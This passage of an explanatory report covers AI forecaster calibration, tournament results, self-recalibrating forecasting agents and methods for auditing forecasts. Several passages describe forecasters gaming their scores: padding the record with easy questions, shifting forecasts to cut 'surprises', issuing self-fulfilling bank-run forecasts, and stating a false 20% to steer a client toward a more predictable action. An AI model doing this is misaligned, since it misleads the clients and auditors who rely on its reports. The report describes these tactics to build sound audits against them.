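Xie and colleagues then trained one of the models, Qwen3-4B, further on the same data in three ways: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
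| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Fine-tuning did best, probably because it minimizes the penalty under the logarithmic rule, which rewards honest probabilities. The training data included the yes-or-no questions about the model's own answers, so the model learned from whether it had been right. But the data came from the same seven kinds of question as the test, and the improvement could be smaller on unfamiliar kinds.

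Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that reinforcement learning and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but their results only partly support this. Both methods slightly lowered calibration error (ECE), which they attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Qwen3-4B had also already been trained with reinforcement learning before the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can repair such a model's confidence, but weak evidence about what made that confidence unreliable.

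Fine-tuning made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to search. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a TriviaQA answer fell below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidence between those values. After fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the model searched on 58% of questions and gained 95% of the accuracy it would have gained by searching every time.

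### Forecasts of real events

In a forecasting tournament, AI systems can't rely on memorized answers because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are due. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament in which a team of ten AI systems competes with ten of the site's professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero means the two teams performed equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

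| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The implied standard error is about three points, so either side could really be ahead by as much as six points. That range practically rules out a gap as large as those in the first half of 2025.

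The team result is more favorable to the bots than the individual ranking, where professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. In the spring, professionals had taken nine of the top ten places. Combining more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of forecasting ability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) takes this to mean that the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. On August 20, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so he has a stake in the result, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human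 forecasters.

Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) writes that the systems doing this well usually come from specialist companies, which add their own software to a language model. He puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. He also considers it an open question how well this success carries over to less common kinds of forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

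Parity in accuracy doesn't imply parity in calibration, since two forecasters can have the same Brier score but different calibration scores.

### Seven agents that read their own record

These tournaments compare forecasters but don't show whether any of them can learn from its settled forecasts. The developer Vyborov describes a system that tries to learn from them without retraining the underlying models. Its seven forecasting agents each cover a subject such as energy, biotechnology or financial markets. Between February and summer 2026, they made 96,161 yes-or-no forecasts, of which 73,552 had been settled.

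A separate agent calculates each forecaster's Brier score and calibration error and sends that forecaster advice, for example that it is underconfident. When a forecast misses the outcome by more than 0.40, another agent works out which assumption failed and stores the lesson. One lesson was that the oil producers' group OPEC+ can change its output in less than the three months usually assumed. The forecasters consult these lessons before making new predictions. The system also records how often forecasts that relied on a given assumption came true, so it can raise an alert when a once reliable assumption starts to fail.

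The agents' overall Brier score was 0.194, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting the rate at which such events happened would have scored 0.217. Five of the seven agents beat this base-rate benchmark on their own questions, one tied with it and one did worse. Vyborov cites published scores of 0.096 for the best human forecasters and 0.12 to 0.21 for other systems based on language models, but those scores are for different questions.

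Vyborov compared five agents before and after the calibration advice began in March, and three improved significantly in both Brier score and surprise rate. The biotechnology agent, told that it was about 11 points underconfident, raised its average confidence by 7.7 points. Its surprise rate fell from 53.4% to 41.5%, and its Brier score improved.

The markets and semiconductor agents also received advice to raise their confidence. They lowered it instead, and their surprise rates rose. The advice was only text that the agents read before forecasting, so they did not have to follow it. A conversion table applied to their answers would not have had this problem.

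The biotechnology agent's Brier score is better evidence of improvement than its surprise rate. If a surprise is any forecast that misses by more than 0.40, a forecast of 59% is a surprise whatever happens, because it misses by at least 0.41. A forecast of 61% is a surprise only if the event fails to happen. An agent can therefore reduce its surprises by moving its forecasts away from 50%, even if it has learned nothing.

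Vyborov's comparison also has no control group. The news changed between the two periods, the agents wrote many of their own questions, and they received stored lessons as well as calibration advice. The agents made new forecasts on the same subjects every few hours, so the 73,552 forecasts must overlap heavily and amount to far fewer independent cases. The agents also search the web and decide for themselves whether their forecasts came true, so the record may contain self-grading errors, although Vyborov says that external outcomes, not the models' opinions, drive all the feedback.

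### Why recalibration can't remove noise

Vyborov reports that at most 6.5% of the agents' error is bias (systematic error in one direction) and that the other 93.5% to 99.7% is noise (inconsistency, as when a judge gives different answers to equivalent questions). He concludes that most recalibration methods target a small part of the problem.

That conclusion needs caution, because he applied this split to forecasts grouped by subject and time horizon. Within any group, the average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Treating all of that variance as noise means that ordinary uncertainty about the events is counted as noise too. For example, the AI analyst's average forecast was 70%, and 63.5% of the events happened, so its average error was 6.5 percentage points. The square of that is 0.0042, less than 2% of its Brier score of 0.230. By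 this calculation more than 98% of its error is noise, although nothing in its record suggests that it would answer the same question differently on another day.

Measuring inconsistency requires asking the same system the same question repeatedly. Vyborov cites work by the forecasting company FutureSearch in which a model gave an event less than a 20% chance in one run and more than 80% in another. About 60% of the variation came from the model's final judgement rather than its search for evidence. FutureSearch's work is stronger evidence that noise is a serious problem than Vyborov's breakdown of his own agents' errors.

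A conversion table can't remove such noise, because it changes every "80%" to the same new value, whether the forecast was sound or distorted by a random error. Suppose half of all events have an 80% chance of happening and half have a 20% chance. A forecaster gives the right figure for a random three-quarters of events and the other figure for the rest. Only 65% of its "80%" forecasts will come true (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65), and 35% of its "20%" forecasts will.

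| Method | Forecasts the client uses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One run, uncorrected | 80% or 20% | 0.2500 |
| One run, recalibrated | 65% or 35% | 0.2275 |
| Average of many runs | 65% or 35% | 0.1825 |
| Average of many runs, recalibrated | 80% or 20% | 0.1600 |

Without a correction, the forecaster scores no better than someone who always says 50%. Recalibrating its single forecasts to 65% and 35% removes only a quarter of the error that noise adds. Averaging many runs gives the same two values, but every likely event now gets 65% and every unlikely event gets 35%. A conversion table can then turn these averages into the true probabilities. Both steps are necessary because averaging removes the noise but leaves the forecasts too close to 50%.

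Averaging works this well only if the runs' errors are independent. If they aren't, combining different systems can help, but the poor result of Metaculus's 274-bot team suggests that adding weaker forecasters can reduce accuracy overall.

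## How should a self-recalibrating system be audited?

An audit should test whether a system's corrected forecasts match outcomes better than its original ones, using a record the system couldn't influence. The order of the steps matters, because flaws in a record are hard to repair once the outcomes are known. Suppose a client audits the AI analyst after the analyst has started applying its own conversion table and now reports 75% where it previously reported 90%.

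### Recording and settling the forecasts

Before each event, the client stores the timestamped forecast where the analyst can't edit it. The entry needs both the original and the corrected probability, or nobody can tell later whether the correction helped. It should also contain the exact question, the model version and the documents the analyst had read.

Before the outcome is known, the auditor also sets the rules for settling each question: which source will decide it, by what deadline, and what happens if that source publishes nothing. The calibration of the Hartford rain forecasts depended on whether a trace of rain counted as rain, and someone who decides this afterwards can unintentionally choose the answer that makes the forecasts look better calibrated.

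Someone other than the analyst then determines how each question turned out, without seeing the stated confidence. Software can do much of this work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

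Automated systems can make mistakes when they determine whether a forecast came true. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for one search-based method. Such errors can make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, so the client should have people re-check a random sample of the recorded outcomes.

### Answers that leak into the test

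Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, so researchers often run a backtest, in which they ask a model about past events as if it were still an earlier date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a model given a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve. If the model's training data include later commentary, it can reproduce the fact that inflation rose instead of inferring this from the statement.

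A model that searches the web can find the answer there too. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 settled Metaculus questions, limiting results to pages dated before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figure was 55%. For a question about North Korean missile launches, a search limited to dates before November 2021 returned a database that was first published in 2017 but included launches up to 2023.

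On 93 questions with such leaks, a model had a Brier score of 0.108 when it read the most revealing pages and 0.242 when it read only leak-free ones. The researchers chose those questions because they had leaks, so the average distortion in a backtest would be smaller.

Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2025 testing a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is no, because the question has already been resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

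Even a faint memory of an outcome can distort a model's score. Suppose an event happened, and a model that would otherwise have given it a 50% chance gives it 75% because it half-remembers the news. Its Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, a leak that moves a forecast halfway to the outcome brings three quarters of the possible gain in score.

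Researchers usually look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's cutoff. Four failed, although none of the answers could have been in their training data. Models have more relevant information about events close to their cutoff, and the check can't separate this legitimate advantage from a leak.

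Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leaked answers from legitimate knowledge, however many questions there are. Auditors need an outside reference, such as a second model with an earlier cutoff, which shows how much of the difference in scores comes from timing. A sudden jump in error at a known cutoff is also evidence of a leak, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses a control group of 827 questions that were all settled after the cutoff of every model it tests.

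Published cutoffs are only approximate, however. Paleka and colleagues recommend adding a buffer of a few months or using the model's release date instead. The client's simplest protection is to count only forecasts the analyst recorded before the event. If she needs a faster answer from a backtest, she should use web pages saved at the time. She should also list the kinds of leak she couldn't rule out, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends.

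### Questions and outcomes that go missing

An analyst can improve its scores by answering easier questions. Suppose it adds 1,000 forecasts of 1% for events that do have a 1% chance, such as a huge earthquake in a given month. Its Brier score falls from 0.230 to about 0.120, and its ECE falls from 0.065 to about 0.033, even though its forecasts about companies, elections and court cases have not improved.

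The client can prevent this by choosing the questions herself or by drawing them at random from a list fixed in advance. Public question sets aren't a neutral substitute. Paleka and colleagues examined 6,402 questions from ForecastBench and found that more than half were about security and defence, and that nearly all of these came from one database of armed conflicts.

Dropping ambiguous questions afterwards can hide failures. The analyst made 300 forecasts at 90% confidence, and 225 came true. Suppose the client later discards 40 as ambiguous, and 35 of those had failed under the original rules. That leaves 220 successes out of 260, which raises the success rate from 75% to 85%. An honest report would give the range, from 73% if all 40 count as failures to 87% if all count as successes. A range that wide means the rules for settling questions were too vague to test the analyst.

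Some outcomes go unrecorded because people acted on the forecast. Suppose a hospital scans patients for an embolism only if a model gives them at least a 20% chance of having one. If 800 of 1,000 patients fall below 20% and go home unscanned, the hospital has no scan results to check those low forecasts against.

The hospital could scan a random 80 of the 800 patients. If the model gave each of them a 5% chance of an embolism and 12 have one, the true rate is about 15%, and roughly 120 of the 800 had an embolism instead of the expected 40. The analysis should count each of the 80 ten times so that the scanned high-risk patients don't dominate the result.

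### Testing the correction on later forecasts

The client should fit the conversion table on one period and test it on a later one. Splitting the forecasts at random would put forecasts about the same election in both halves, so the table would be tested on outcomes already used to fit it.

Suppose the table comes from the analyst's original 1,000 forecasts, and the analyst then makes another 1,000, spread over the three levels in the same way. This time, 78% of the "90%" forecasts come true, as do 66% of the "70%" forecasts and 49% of the "50%" forecasts.

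| Forecasts for the later period | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.221 | 0.055 |
| Corrected with the earlier table | 0.217 | 0.016 |
| Earlier base rate, 63.5% every time | 0.229 | 0.010 |

The correction helped, though less than it would have on the old forecasts. Forecasting the base rate every time again gives the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score, so the client needs both measures. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score.

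The client also needs results for subgroups that she named in advance. Suppose 100 of the new "90%" forecasts were about court cases, and 60 of them came true, compared with 174 of the other 200. The corrected figure of 75% is then 15 points too high for court cases and 12 points too low for everything else, where the original 90% was only 3 points too high.

Comparing a model with human forecasters is useful only if the model isn't copying them. Many test questions come from prediction markets, and a model that searches the web can find the market's current probability. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model that probability and measuring how much it improves on it.

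One event can also largely determine the results of a single test period. A forecaster in September 2024 who treated the US presidential election as already decided would have been right or wrong about many 2025 questions together. If a client compares many systems, the best scorer may just have guessed the election correctly. Testing over several periods with different starting dates makes it less likely that a system will come out ahead by luck.

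### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose the analyst's "90%" claims really come true with frequency *f*. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm if 90% is right, the client needs about

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)))/(0.9 − *f*)]²

settled forecasts. The number 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, because luck takes a calibrated forecaster more than 1.96 standard errors from 90% about one time in 20. The number 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection.

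| True frequency of "90%" claims | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 40 |
| 80% | 85 |
| 85% | 315 |
| 88% | 1,850 |

These figures count only forecasts at 90%. The analyst uses that level 30% of the time, so she would have to make about 1,050 forecasts to get 315 at 90%, and about three times as many if the client wants separate answers for companies, elections and court cases. She also needs more if the outcomes are correlated. If the forecasts come in groups of 15 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, she needs 2.4 times as many, or about 760 at the 90% level.

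A small audit that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence of calibration. With 40 forecasts, the client would fail to detect a true frequency of 85% about three times in four.

Showing that the correction helps can take more data than showing that the analyst was overconfident. Replacing 90% with 75% improves the Brier score only if the predicted events in the new data happen less than 82.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two. If the true frequency is 75%, distinguishing it from 82.5% takes about 220 forecasts, compared with 40 to distinguish it from 90%.

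### Checking more than once

Few clients will wait for 315 outcomes before looking at the results. But if a client tests the growing record at the 5% level each month and stops at the first alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm rises above 5%. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced checks, 19% after ten and 37% after 100.

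Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, writes that daily checks at this level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. This is true if each check uses a new batch of outcomes. If each check uses the whole record so far, false alarms build up more slowly, but one is still certain eventually.

Waiting until a planned date to check calibration can hide errors. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who updates her model and plans to test it after a year. If she sees a strong bias halfway through and tests the model then, an ordinary test is not valid, because the data influenced when she ran it. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year could cancel the first, and a test on the full year would miss both.

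Their solution uses e-values, which work like winnings from a bet against the forecaster. The client starts with an imaginary $1 and suspects that the "90%" claims come true only 75% of the time. When a claim is settled, she multiplies her money by about 0.83 (0.75/0.90) if it was true and by 2.5 (0.25/0.10) if it was false. If 90% is the right figure, she breaks even on average, since 0.9 × 0.75/0.90 + 0.1 × 0.25/0.10 = 1.

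Ville's inequality then limits her chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20, however long she plays. She can check after every outcome and reject the forecasts as soon as she has $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. After ten forecasts with seven successes, she would have $4.36. If the true frequency is 75%, she would reach $20 after about 35 forecasts on average.

The bet has to suit the error, because the same bet tends to lose money if the true frequency is 85%. A bet designed for 85% would reach $20 after about 260 forecasts on average, but about one time in ten it would take more than 500.

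Long-range forecasts complicate the method because the client has to place new bets before the earlier ones are settled. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes a stricter rule. For monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the client runs 12 separate bets and averages the highest amount each has reached. That average has to reach about $135 instead of $20.

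Grob and colleagues applied e-values to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Calibration failed in distinct episodes. One family of statistical models gave badly overconfident forecasts of US inflation during the global financial crisis and of euro-area inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the whole period often missed such episodes.

### When the model changes

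An update to the analyst can immediately make its conversion table obsolete. Farran's method is designed to detect such changes. It combines many bets, each on a different possible starting date for a change, and raises an alarm when the pattern of forecasting errors shifts. An analyst whose "90%" claims consistently come true 75% of the time wouldn't trigger the alarm. The method suits a client who already corrects for that error and only needs to know whether it has changed.

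In simulations with a change after 2,500 cases, the method detected it about as often as the best alternatives, but took much longer when the change affected only some kinds of input. A change that goes unnoticed for long also becomes harder to detect, because the new errors gradually enter the record that Farran uses for comparison.

If the developer announces the update, the client should start a new record and, ideally, run both versions on the same new questions for a while. The old questions are a poor test of the new model because its training data may include the answers.

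### Forecasts that bring themselves about

All of these checks can fail if the forecast changes the outcome, as when a predicted bank failure frightens depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues work through a case in which a newspaper's AI publishes a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and the actual chance of a run becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
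|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasting a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run causes runs at exactly the forecast rate. The 10% and 90% forecasts get the same expected Brier score, although the 90% forecast ruins far more banks. A forecast of 100% gets the best expected score, even though it slightly overstates the chance of a run and causes one almost every time. An auditor would see that the forecaster said 100% and was right in about 95% of cases, but not that most of those banks would have survived a forecast of 10%.

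Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule rewards inaccurate forecasts in some situations. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed rule can make the highest-scoring forecast almost honest if the forecaster's influence is limited. But this rule is impractical because it must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

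They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The forecast with the best Brier score typically had an error about as large as putting one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven points too low. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had earlier also shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages it.

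One later response is to ask for conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* describes a hypothetical in which a forecast of many Covid cases always leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and therefore many cases. Either forecast turns out wrong, but a forecaster can still correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

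Conditional forecasts allow a new kind of manipulation, because only the chosen action produces an outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the client takes the first action, and the expected logarithmic penalty is 0.69. If the forecaster falsely says 20% for the first action, the client takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56. The false 20% is never tested, because the record contains only the 25% forecasts, which come true 25% of the time.

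Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the client towards a predictable action, because doing so helps every forecaster equally. Hudson proves that a client who judges each action by its most favourable forecast will choose the best action. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a simple artificial environment. In practice, two copies of one model could share a mistaken belief, and their equal scores wouldn't reveal it.

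Better calibration tests can't ensure that forecasts are useful when the forecasts influence outcomes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always learn to be calibrated in this setting, both overall and within groups chosen in advance. But such forecasts can be almost useless. Suppose a lender offers harsh terms to anyone forecast to have a 50% chance of repaying, and half of those borrowers then default. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even if every borrower would have repaid had the lender forecast 100% and offered better terms.

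To detect this kind of influence, the client can keep a random half of the forecasts sealed until the events are over. If "90%" claims come true 90% of the time when published and 80% when sealed, publication is changing the outcomes. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 200 forecasts in each half. For bank runs, the difference could be much larger and need fewer forecasts to detect, but sealing a forecast also withholds a warning that may have been justified.
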